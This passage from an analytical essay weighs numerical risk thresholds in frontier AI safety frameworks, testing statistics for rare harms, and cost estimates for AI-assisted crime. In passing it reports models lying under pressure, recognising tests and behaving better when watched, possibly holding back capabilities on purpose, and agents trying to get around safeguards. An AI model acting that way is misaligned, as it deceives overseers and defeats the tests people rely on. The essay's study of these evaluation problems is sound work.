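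Capability tests can also be gamed. A company that doesn't want to add safeguards can test its model half-heartedly and fail to find a dangerous ability. But outsiders with access to the model can repeat a capability test, unlike a guess about what terrorists will do next year.

### The two numbers xAI adopted and dropped

xAI, which makes the Grok models, tried numerical criteria and then abandoned them. Its draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills when it came out that July. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out.

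xAI (2025) kept the August framework's two other numbers in its December version. For chemical and biological weapons, the company used an internal set of harmless and restricted questions, developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. It would accept a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones.

For loss of control, xAI used MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. xAI would accept a model that lied in fewer than half of the items.

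Critics replied that meeting these numbers would show very little about safety. xAI did not specify whether the restricted questions included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, and a model's score on ordinary wording hardly matters once somebody finds a jailbreak that works on every question. Two models that both score 5% can also differ in how well they withstand repeated attempts. If every rewording of a question has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tries 45 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. If the model instead refuses the same 95% of questions however people word them, rewording those questions achieves nothing.

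The MASK criterion was worse because it measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with whether it would act against its developers. A model with hidden aims could still answer honestly in a test, and xAI acknowledged that a system may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

The limit was also looser than it sounds. Evasions and refusals do not count as lies, so a model could pass while seldom telling the truth. Grok 2 lied in 63% of items and gave honest answers in only 14%.

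About a week after publishing the August framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, whose model card reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, well over the limit. xAI argued that the model was meant for coding and had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4, but its criterion made no exception for coding models or less dangerous ones. In the December framework, xAI kept the limit but allowed that the expected benefits of some releases might outweigh the risks shown by a benchmark. Its example was giving a model with strong hacking skills to trusted defenders.

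The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June has neither number. The company now applies acceptance criteria "incorporating a margin of security" and reviews "risk tiers", but it defines neither term. It also describes how it decides whether a model has reached a threshold, but gives no threshold.

Some of the new text addresses the critics' objections. xAI commits to estimating the probability and severity of each risk, checking test results against other evidence such as expert red-teaming, and considering how reliable its methods are, so a release no longer depends on one weak score. But outsiders would now find it almost impossible to show that a release had broken the rules.

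The critics were right that these numbers were poor measures of safety. But without xAI's written limit of 1 in 2, people could not have seen that Grok Code Fast 1 had failed. Publishing a number also creates a legal risk for a company. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. That gives every company a reason to prefer vague wording, whether or not it influenced xAI.

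### The numbers in other companies' frameworks

Other leading developers also use numbers, but not for the probability of harm. Anthropic's numbers come from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026. Stelling and colleagues quote the numbers from OpenAI and Google.

| Framework | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Double | The pace of AI progress compared with earlier years |
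| Anthropic, 2026 | Within a factor of 5 | The cost of replacing all its researchers and research engineers with AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | One fifth | The time a generational improvement takes compared with equivalent progress in 2024 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | The size of harm that counts as severe |
| Google, second version | Double | The pace of AI development compared with 2020–2024 |

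OpenAI's definition of severe harm is half of a risk threshold. It gives the severity but not the probability that the company would accept.

A number can be exact and still leave people unsure when a model has reached it. Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of progress at the old rate in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold, so a doubled pace means 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. It must also be plausible that AI doing the research caused much of the doubling.

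Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. One difficulty was whether to count cases where AI only kept progress from slowing. The company decided not to, and it acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The third version of Google's framework replaced its numerical threshold, a doubled pace, with "substantially accelerating", which could mean almost anything. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has since added "tracked" tiers below its critical levels. These should give earlier warning of a dangerous ability, but they still don't specify a probability of harm.

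In 2024 Anthropic also dropped its sixfold buffer below capability thresholds, explaining that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer. Someone worried about false precision should do the same, and the explanation lets outsiders judge the change. Stelling and colleagues found that Google and xAI had weakened several commitments without clear justification, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards.

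### Can testers tell when a model crosses the line?

The case for capability thresholds rests on the assumption that testers can tell when a model has reached one. Anthropic built its policy on that assumption in 2023 and found it only partly true. When it rewrote the policy, it reported that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected (Anthropic, 2026).

Biology was the main example. Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. Passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high either, because answering questions about viruses is much easier than making a virus. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

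Anthropic dealt with the doubt by adding the safeguards anyway. This rule is sensible and avoids the need to agree on a probability, but it works only if a company can provide the safeguards. Anthropic found the first set manageable. It warns that one company may be unable to provide the protection needed for later models, and cites a RAND report for the view that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". If a safeguard is very expensive or does not exist, a company has a much stronger motive to decide that an ambiguous result falls below the limit.

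A test may also understate what a model can do. Stelling and colleagues gave five of the twelve companies they studied a score of zero on explaining how their testing matches the effort a real attacker would make. Some models might also hold back deliberately, a possibility that Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Capabilities are easier to measure than the probability of a disaster, but by less than the early frameworks assumed.

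### Red lines

Meta's framework comes closest to a list of red lines. According to Stelling and colleagues, it lists catastrophic outcomes that the company must try to prevent, such as a fully automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. Meta promises to stop development if its safeguards cannot prevent them. But the rule applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" the outcome, so it may never apply to a model that is no more dangerous than competing models.

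A red line around an outcome also requires a judgment about probability, because almost any capable model has some chance of contributing to a disaster. A rule that allowed no chance at all would ban almost all of them, so a developer who wants to release one has to decide what probability is low enough.

Red lines work better for actions than for levels of risk. An inspector can check whether a company published a model's weights or let a model run without monitoring. Somebody still has to judge which actions are dangerous enough to forbid, but enforcing the rule doesn't require estimating risk.

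### Safety cases

A safety case must persuade a reader that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe three common kinds of argument a developer can make: that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm.

In its policy, Anthropic now asks for this sort of argument instead of a fixed list of controls, which it found "overly rigid" for future models. To protect against amateurs making known chemical or biological weapons, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Developers will probably have to show that users cannot reliably bypass the safeguards and that opportunistic thieves cannot steal the model.

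Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three kinds of argument in its section on AI systems that might act against their developers. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that hidden harmful tendencies are unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Smaller claims support each of these, so a critic can dispute a particular step instead of the whole conclusion, which a benchmark score doesn't allow.

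An argument made in words still has to combine uncertain estimates. One of the report's main claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment (roughly, harmful aims that would show up across most situations) is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Of the four lines of evidence for this claim, Anthropic takes two to show that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two to show that it is "somewhat unlikely".

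For illustration, suppose that someone starts from even odds, that "unlikely" means 15% and that "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. If the four lines of evidence are independent, the odds combine to

(15/85)² × (30/70)² = 0.0057

or a probability of about 0.6%. If all four depend on the same assumption, the probability may be no lower than 15%. Anthropic lists one assumption that could matter in this way, since it may have underestimated how often models recognise that they are in a test. Most readers would want to know whether "very unlikely" meant nearer 0.6% or 15%, so a safety case can be more useful with a rough number in it.

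A safety case also needs a competent and independent judge, because a company can always find its own argument convincing. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, and recommends that third parties eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

### The tolerance behind a capability threshold

Supporters of risk thresholds reply that a capability threshold contains a hidden judgement about how much harm is tolerable. Stelling and colleagues argue more generally that a company that decides its safeguards are good enough has accepted the remaining risk, so it always has a risk tolerance, whether or not it states one. If the tolerance is unstated, outsiders cannot easily examine it or notice when the company loosens it.

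The researchers, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, measured how much companies do state by scoring 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs its own decisions, with each of these four areas weighted equally. Scores ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary practice. One researcher first scored most of the criteria and another scored those on governance, then two more reviewed all 780 scores.

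Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Scores for defining a risk tolerance were mostly lower. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. No company combined a probability with a severity, and none documented how it arrived at its tolerance.

These scores describe documents and not conduct, and a company could earn marks for a clear threshold that was far too lax. The criteria also reward numerical tolerances, so a company that rejects them on principle was bound to do badly. The low scores show that companies leave their tolerances unstated, but not that stating them would make anyone safer. (The study also reports that no company set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, which is hard to square with xAI's 1 in 20.)

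The argument about hidden tolerances has to stand on its own, and it is easy to test with invented numbers. Suppose a developer adds safeguards only when a model raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen by at least 5 percentage points. A model just below that level gets none. If novices use it for one attempt every five years, it adds about

0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01

or a 1 in 100 chance a year of a successful attempt. If they make one attempt every 500 years, it adds 1 in 10,000.

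So the threshold does involve a judgement, because the developer has decided to accept whatever risk a model just below it creates. But opponents of numerical limits are right that this judgement does not imply a specific number. The tolerated risk varies a hundredfold depending on the rate of attempts, which nobody knows, so writing "1 in 1,000" beside the threshold would not make it better founded.

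Critics of numerical limits have a weaker case if they conclude that developers should state nothing. A developer that can't settle on a single probability could still publish a range for the chance of harm, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and explain why it accepts a threshold that might allow the higher chance. If nearly everyone would reject a 1 in 100 chance, the developer should tighten the threshold or find evidence that rules out a chance that high.

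The same test shows how loosely Anthropic's standard is worded. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 1,000 without AI. If "significantly more likely" means 10% more likely, the standard would allow AI to add up to about 1 in 10,000 to that yearly risk. If it means twice as likely, the standard would allow ten times as much.

### Evidence on whether numbers help

Release decisions would provide the most direct evidence of whether numerical limits improve decisions. They do if companies with numerical criteria delay or repair models that miss them, while companies with verbal criteria release similar models anyway. xAI's record is evidence against this, since it released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model missed the limit, and dropped its draft thresholds after Grok 4 had exceeded them. But xAI is only one company, and its numerical criteria were unusually weak.

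If a limit allows a model to answer at most 5% of the harmful questions on a test, many scores of 4.8% and few of 5.2% could be a sign of gaming, though they could also mean that developers keep improving a model until it passes. Outsiders could tell the difference by testing the model on new questions of the same kind. If it also answers about 5% of those, it has probably improved, but if it answers 15%, the developer has mostly trained it to pass the test.

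Researchers could also test whether numerical limits create false confidence. They could give panels of experts the same evidence about a set of models, some with serious flaws known to the researchers. Half the panels would apply a numerical limit and half would judge a written safety case. If the panels with a limit approved more of the flawed models because their estimates fell just under it, that would be good evidence of false confidence. If they caught more of the flawed models without rejecting more of the sound ones, the case against numerical limits would be much weaker.

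## Whether low harm rates can be measured

A limit of one harm per million conversations achieves little if nobody can tell a system that meets it from one that exceeds it a hundredfold. Supporters of absolute limits expect measurement to improve enough, as it did in nuclear power, while opponents of numerical limits expect the numbers to remain guesses. The four views differ most on whether low harm rates can be measured, and the answer depends heavily on whether the harm happens every day or has never happened.

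### The rule of three

Suppose testers run n conversations with a system and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

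p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, showing that a harm rate is below p takes about 3 ÷ p trials without harm. The medical chatbot's test limit of 1 in 9 million came from dividing a harm limit of 1 in 100,000 by uncertainty factors. Showing that the chatbot meets it would take about 27 million such trials.

| Rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time needed at a million conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
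| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 9 million | 27 million | 27 days |
| 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion | 820 years |

If a test conversation cost one cent to run and grade, 27 million of them would cost $270,000, which a large developer could easily afford. Checking the test limit in the last row, which six uncertainty factors of 10 would produce, would cost $3 billion.

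The test can still be useful after a few failures, but it needs more conversations. The upper bound is about 4.7 ÷ n with one failure and 6.3 ÷ n with two, so the chatbot would need 43 million or 57 million conversations, respectively. A system that meets the limit can also fail the test by chance. If its true rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 27 million conversations without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

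Developers can also pass by luck if they repeat the test and report only the best run. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of a clean run, so a developer who ran the whole test 14 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one. To report the result honestly, developers have to include every run.

### Why AI tests are weaker than they look

The rule of three assumes that every trial is an independent draw from the conversations real users will have. Tests of AI systems seldom come close to meeting this assumption.

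A developer could reach 27 million trials by sending each of 1,000 prompts 27,000 times. If each prompt either always causes a failure or never does, the repeats add no information, and a clean record shows only that fewer than about 3 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous. Most prompts are less extreme than that. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for repeated measurements:

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

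Here m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Even if ρ is only 0.01, the 27 million trials are equivalent to about 100,000 independent ones, so the upper bound rises from 1 in 9 million to about 1 in 33,000.

Asking each question only once has the opposite problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with 313 harmful requests. When the model gave one answer to each request, choosing the most likely word at every step, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 varied answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Testers therefore need many prompts and many answers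 to each.

The inference is weaker still if models recognise when they are being tested. Suppose a model recognises 98.9% of tests, about as many as GPT-5.2 did, and behaves perfectly in those but normally in the rest. Only 1.1% of the 27 million trials, about 300,000, would then be informative, and a clean record would rule out only harm rates above 1 in 100,000. Nobody has shown that models generally behave this way, but a clean record cannot rule it out, because a model that did so could produce the same record.

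Williams and colleagues largely avoid this problem by replaying real conversations with the new model. GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in its alignment tests, depending on the test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In the replayed conversations, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. Sample size remains a problem. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Even if they had all been independent trials of a single model and none had shown harm, they would have ruled out only rates above about 1 in 430,000, which is 20 times the limit for the medical chatbot.

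Real use also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of bad behaviour, the rate varied more during a single release than between releases, so a measured rate may not hold a few months later. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation.

Errors in grading matter more as the harm gets rarer. If an AI grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will produce about 2,700 false alarms in 27 million conversations, all of which people will have to check. If the grader also misses 30% of the dangerous answers, the developer needs about 39 million conversations with no dangerous answers found, instead of 27 million, to support the same limit.

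### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

Some methods reach rare failures without waiting for them to occur by chance. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, in which they deliberately make an unsafe version of the model, collect its harmful answers, and calculate how likely the original model was to give each one. For k sampled answers, the estimate is

harm rate ≈ (1 ÷ k) × sum over harmful answers of (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version)

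Suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers out of 500, and the original model is a thousandth as likely to give each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of answers to estimate that rate with any precision.

In their experiments, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with one-twentieth to one-tenth as many answers. If the same reduction held at much lower rates, it would cut the chatbot's 27 million conversations to between 1.4 and 2.7 million. But the team checked the method against samples of 10,000 answers per prompt, which are too small to confirm its accuracy at rates far below 1 in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's inner workings, and it produces an estimate for only one prompt at a time, so the developer still has to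 know which prompts people will send.

Another approach is to extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a small sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's probability p of producing a bad answer and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least that high. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of prompts.

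To see what the line implies, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method relies on the exponent shrinking by a third again with every tenfold increase in prompts, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A model that looked safe in a small trial could therefore fail often on a few of the prompts it receives in real use.

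The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, forecasts for the single worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than tenfold.

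These results are impressive for such a long extrapolation, but an uncertainty factor of 10 for the worst-prompt forecasts could be too small in more than one case in twenty. The forecasts also depend on test prompts and real prompts coming from the same source, which stops being true if an attacker invents a new kind of prompt after release.

Newer work also depends on a chosen set of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to find severe failures and estimate their probability without seeing inside the model, and tests it on 12 models. Its main example is answers that use extreme amounts of computing power, and its probabilities hold only for a stated reference distribution of prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. A red team that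 makes a model fail in an afternoon has shown that the failure rate is above zero, but has learned little about how often ordinary users will see the same failure.

### What companies count after release

Once a system is in use, its developer has plenty of conversations to analyze, but most published figures measure something other than harm.

In October 2025, OpenAI released estimates of how many people talk to ChatGPT during a crisis. Çelebi (2025) reports that 0.15% of the more than 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week expressed suicidal thoughts. Platformer converts OpenAI's percentages into weekly numbers of people: about 1.2 million had conversations that suggested plans to harm themselves, 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million showed signs of an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

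These figures describe the users' distress, and much of it would exist without ChatGPT. Platformer notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. To get a harm rate, OpenAI would also have to report how often ChatGPT made things worse.

Even the counts of people are uncertain. OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the results. The 560,000 people reported to show signs of psychosis or mania are 0.07% of weekly users. If the detection system wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms.

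ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports that in OpenAI's published tests, GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o, in a sample of 630. It also reports that OpenAI's latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. A sample of 630 is large enough to show a big improvement but too small to show that failures are rare, because even zero failures would only rule out rates above 1 in 210.

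The closest published figure to a harm rate in real use is still Williams and colleagues' 3.7 cases of unsafe help with self-harm per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. At a billion replies a day, that rate would mean 37,000 cases a day.

OpenAI's reporting in 2026 has moved towards what the company does about dangerous users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes a company post of 30 October that reports more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, without a breakdown. At a billion conversations a day, that would be about one referral per 460 million conversations. This rate doesn't show that danger is rare, because the number of referrals also depends on what the company looks for and how readily it calls the police. An article published by the Pulitzer Center describes a tiny OpenAI team that could not keep up with the disturbing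 messages it had to review. Hiring more reviewers might raise the number of referrals even if users behaved the same.

| Published figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million a week | People whose conversations suggest plans to harm themselves | How ChatGPT answered, and what they did next |
| 52% fewer | Undesired answers about self-harm in a test, GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o | The rate in ordinary use |
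| 3.7 per 100,000 | GPT-5.4 replies that a grader judged to be unsafe help with self-harm | Injuries, and harm that builds up over a long conversation |
| More than 200 in three months | Referrals to law enforcement | Conversations screened, and threats missed |

A count of bad replies can also miss a failure elsewhere in the system. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on safeguards that were supposed to warn parents when a teenager was at risk. Every reply in such a conversation could be acceptable even if the system never alerted the parents.

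OpenAI has promised a fuller account in its first Community Safety Report. According to Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026), the report is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, including how well the company's safeguards work. The report would be much more useful if it gave the number of conversations screened and an estimate of how many dangerous ones the screening missed.

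Incident databases, which collect reports of AI harms from the news and other sources, are independent of the companies but also have gaps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that some incidents are more likely to be reported than others, that estimates of the damage differ between sources, and that many entries do not record which tools the AI system used or how much it contributed to the harm. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's role even when other sources confirm it.

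The databases also don't record how much AI systems are used, which is needed to calculate a rate of harm. If reported incidents double from 50 to 100 in a year while the number of conversations triples, the rate per conversation has fallen by a third. Even that conclusion is doubtful if press coverage also doubled, because the additional reports may reflect the additional coverage. Incident databases are therefore poor evidence that a kind of harm is rare, though they are good evidence that it can happen.

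### Estimating the cost of AI-assisted cybercrime

For misuse that could cause a catastrophe, Anterola and colleagues made one of the most detailed public attempts at a number in July 2026. They wanted a common minimum threshold for the leading AI companies, whose own thresholds are hard to compare. Their unit is expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that each succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. They calculate this with and without AI and add up the differences across all types of attack.

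Suppose criminals make a million attempts a year at one type of attack, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm is $500 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts by 10% and the success rate to 1.2%, the harm becomes 1.1 million × 0.012 × $50,000 = $660 million, so AI adds $160 million.

The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure comes from another team, which reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined surveys of victims with data on security spending. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound, because many victims never report a crime.

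They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. For comparison they use $1 billion, a figure from California's AI safety law. To stay below it, a developer would have to restrict access until misuse fell to 1.5% of what public access would allow. All these amounts scale with the baseline:

| Yearly cybercrime losses without AI | Harm added by public access | Share of that harm allowed under a $1 billion limit |
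|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $136 billion | 0.74% |

Estimated losses from public access exceed $1 billion at every baseline in the table. This conclusion relies on the estimate that AI adds about 13.6% to cybercrime losses, but at the central baseline the increase would have to be below 0.2% to reverse it. The conclusion about access for vetted customers is much less secure, because it changes within the plausible range of baselines.

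The team acknowledges that little evidence supports the 13.6%. They estimated the number of attacks of each type, most of the success rates, and the effect of restricting access, and they adjusted the attack figures to add up to $500 billion. They also count no benefit from AI that helps defenders. If such AI offset three-quarters of the harm from low-skill, high-volume crime, the total would fall to about $31 billion, still far above $1 billion. That comparison is loose because the California figure refers to the damage from a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small crimes.

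The best-measured input is how often a model completes a whole simulated attack, and even that is imprecise. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 56% for its true success rate. About 60 attempts with the same success rate would narrow the interval to roughly 10% to 30%. The paper also lists a model with no successes in 10 attempts as having a success rate below 5%, but 10 failures can only rule out rates above 26%. Ruling out rates above 5% would take 59 attempts without a success.

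Anterola and colleagues propose that companies strengthen their safeguards once the lower end of the confidence interval is above zero. With the type of interval they use, one success is enough to meet this condition, however many attempts fail. The rule is a capability threshold, and the researchers say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. This is sensible because the figures are so uncertain, but it means their most usable proposal does not rely on the estimate of harm.

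### Why there is no biological number yet

The same formula failed for biological weapons. There is some data on cybercrime attempts, successes and losses, but sophisticated biological attacks have been very rare in modern times. The number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate, and the death toll is hypothetical. Anterola and colleagues concluded that they could not set a defensible limit.

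They also looked for a test that could replace the missing history. It had to cover the whole task, be hard enough that models don't already score near the maximum, and have support from more than one company. No test they found met all three conditions. Models already score near the maximum on some of the written questions, and written questions are a weak guide to how much practical help a model can give.

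Anthropic's trials with human participants come closer. People with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the warning threshold of 2.0 that Anthropic had set in advance. Reviewers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so both changes could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 might also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

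Larger trials would help. A trial would need about 340 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in novices' success rate from 5% to 10%. This would be expensive but possible, though it would measure only their success rate, not the number of attempts.

### Asking experts for the missing probabilities

When there are no data, risk analysts usually ask experts. In 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues proposed a six-step method for AI, which Anterola and colleagues follow in part. Analysts define a scenario, break it into steps, estimate the risk without AI, and choose tests that indicate how much AI could help. Experts then estimate a range for how much an AI with a given test score would change the probability of each step. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and combines them into a range for the total harm.

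Researchers often question the experts through a Delphi study, in which the experts answer separately, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. This reduces the influence of whoever speaks first or loudest, but it is slow. The cybercrime study that applied Murray's method to nine scenarios used a human panel for only one. Jackson and colleagues say that few people know both a field such as biosecurity and what current AI systems can do.

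Some researchers use language models in place of human experts. The models are cheap and their estimates can closely track those of human experts, but this approach risks circularity because estimates of how dangerous AI systems are would come partly from an AI system. Agreement with human experts also provides little reassurance when nobody knows whether the humans are right.

The workshop paper gives two reasons such estimates may be too low. First, analysts can model only some of the ways a disaster could happen. If their scenarios cover a third of the total risk and add up to 1 in 30,000 a year, the true figure is 1 in 10,000. Second, most models treat the steps leading to a disaster as independent, although a system that is good at one step is often good at the next. If each of two steps succeeds 10% of the time, both succeed 1% of the time when they are independent, but up to 10% of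 the time when the same attackers succeed at both. A model with ten uncertain inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that could be correlated, far more than experts can reliably estimate.

A more basic problem is that nobody can check the estimates against outcomes. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and Jackson and colleagues note that near misses are poorly documented. Analysts can vary each input to see which ones matter most, or compare several models built on different assumptions. These tests can show that an estimate is fragile, but an estimate that passes them may still be wrong.

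*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post by the non-profit SaferAI, argues that early estimates of nuclear reactor risk were poor, but that publishing them invited outside criticism and led to better methods and safer plants. This history gives some support to using expert estimates for AI. The comparison is incomplete, though, because nuclear engineers could count how often pumps and valves failed while they waited for better estimates of meltdowns, and AI developers would need something similar to count.

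For now, expert estimates are more useful for choosing between safeguards than for deciding whether a system stays within a limit. Two panels' estimates of the yearly damage from an attack might differ by a factor of 100, yet the panels could still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. Showing that a system stays within a limit requires a reliable upper bound on harm, and the workshop's participants thought many current methods give something closer to a lower bound.

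### Which harms can carry a tested number

| Kind of harm | What current evidence supports | Data that would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers that a grader can recognise in one reply | A tested rate, down to roughly 1 in 100,000 before release and lower in real use | Random checks of conversations that nobody flagged, with separate rates for children |
| Harm that builds up over months of use | No tested rate | Studies that follow the same users over time |
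| Injuries and deaths | No tested rate | Health records linked to conversations, with consent and a comparison group |
| AI-assisted cybercrime | A success rate in simulated attacks, with a wide interval, and a rough estimate of losses | More test attempts, and crime reports that record AI's role |
| Engineered epidemics and loss of control | A range of expert opinion | Large trials that others can repeat, and records of near misses |

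For the harms in the first row, it can be easier to check the harm limit in real use than the test limit before release. The medical chatbot's harm limit is 1 in 100,000, so about 300,000 real conversations without a dangerous answer would support it, while the test limit would require 27 million test conversations. A developer could release the chatbot to 1% of its users, who would have 10,000 conversations a day, and complete the check in a month. If the true rate were ten times the limit, a dangerous answer would occur about once a day, and careful reviewers would probably notice within a week. Some users would get bad advice during the trial, so this approach is acceptable only when the harm is limited and the developer can withdraw the system quickly.

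Random checks would make the figures for these harms much more credible. If reviewers read 300,000 randomly chosen conversations that the automatic filters had passed and found nothing dangerous, then probably fewer than about 1 in 100,000 of all passed conversations would be dangerous. Reading that many would take a lot of work, but several companies could share the cost of an independent team, and AI graders could do most of the reading if people regularly checked their accuracy.

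To estimate how many injuries bad answers cause, researchers need to compare users who received them with similar people who did not, because many users in a crisis would have come to harm anyway. This requires linking conversations held by developers to outcomes recorded by hospitals and coroners. Doing so raises serious privacy problems, but medical researchers already do comparable work with prescriptions.

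Near misses are the most promising source of data on catastrophes, although even a perfect record would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose AI agents tried to get around their safeguards 1,000 times in a year and the safeguards stopped every attempt. By the rule of three, the safeguards' true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean about three successes if the agents made as many attempts the next year.

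## Who should choose the limit

Testers can use the rule of three to put an upper bound on how often a system does harm, but somebody still has to decide whether that bound is low enough and whether 95% confidence is enough. Most of the people who would be hurt by a bad decision have no part in making it.

### Why experts cannot settle it alone

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists make value judgements even when they only report facts. Any conclusion might be wrong, so drawing one involves inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. How much evidence to demand should therefore depend on how bad each mistake would be. In one of her examples, about dioxin, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline cases as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous and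 leads to a stricter limit, so how a pathologist classifies doubtful slides affects how well the public is protected.

The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI system. Let H be the loss from releasing a system that exceeds the limit, and B the loss from holding back one that meets it. If p is the probability that the system exceeds the limit, release has the lower expected loss when p × H is less than (1 − p) × B, or

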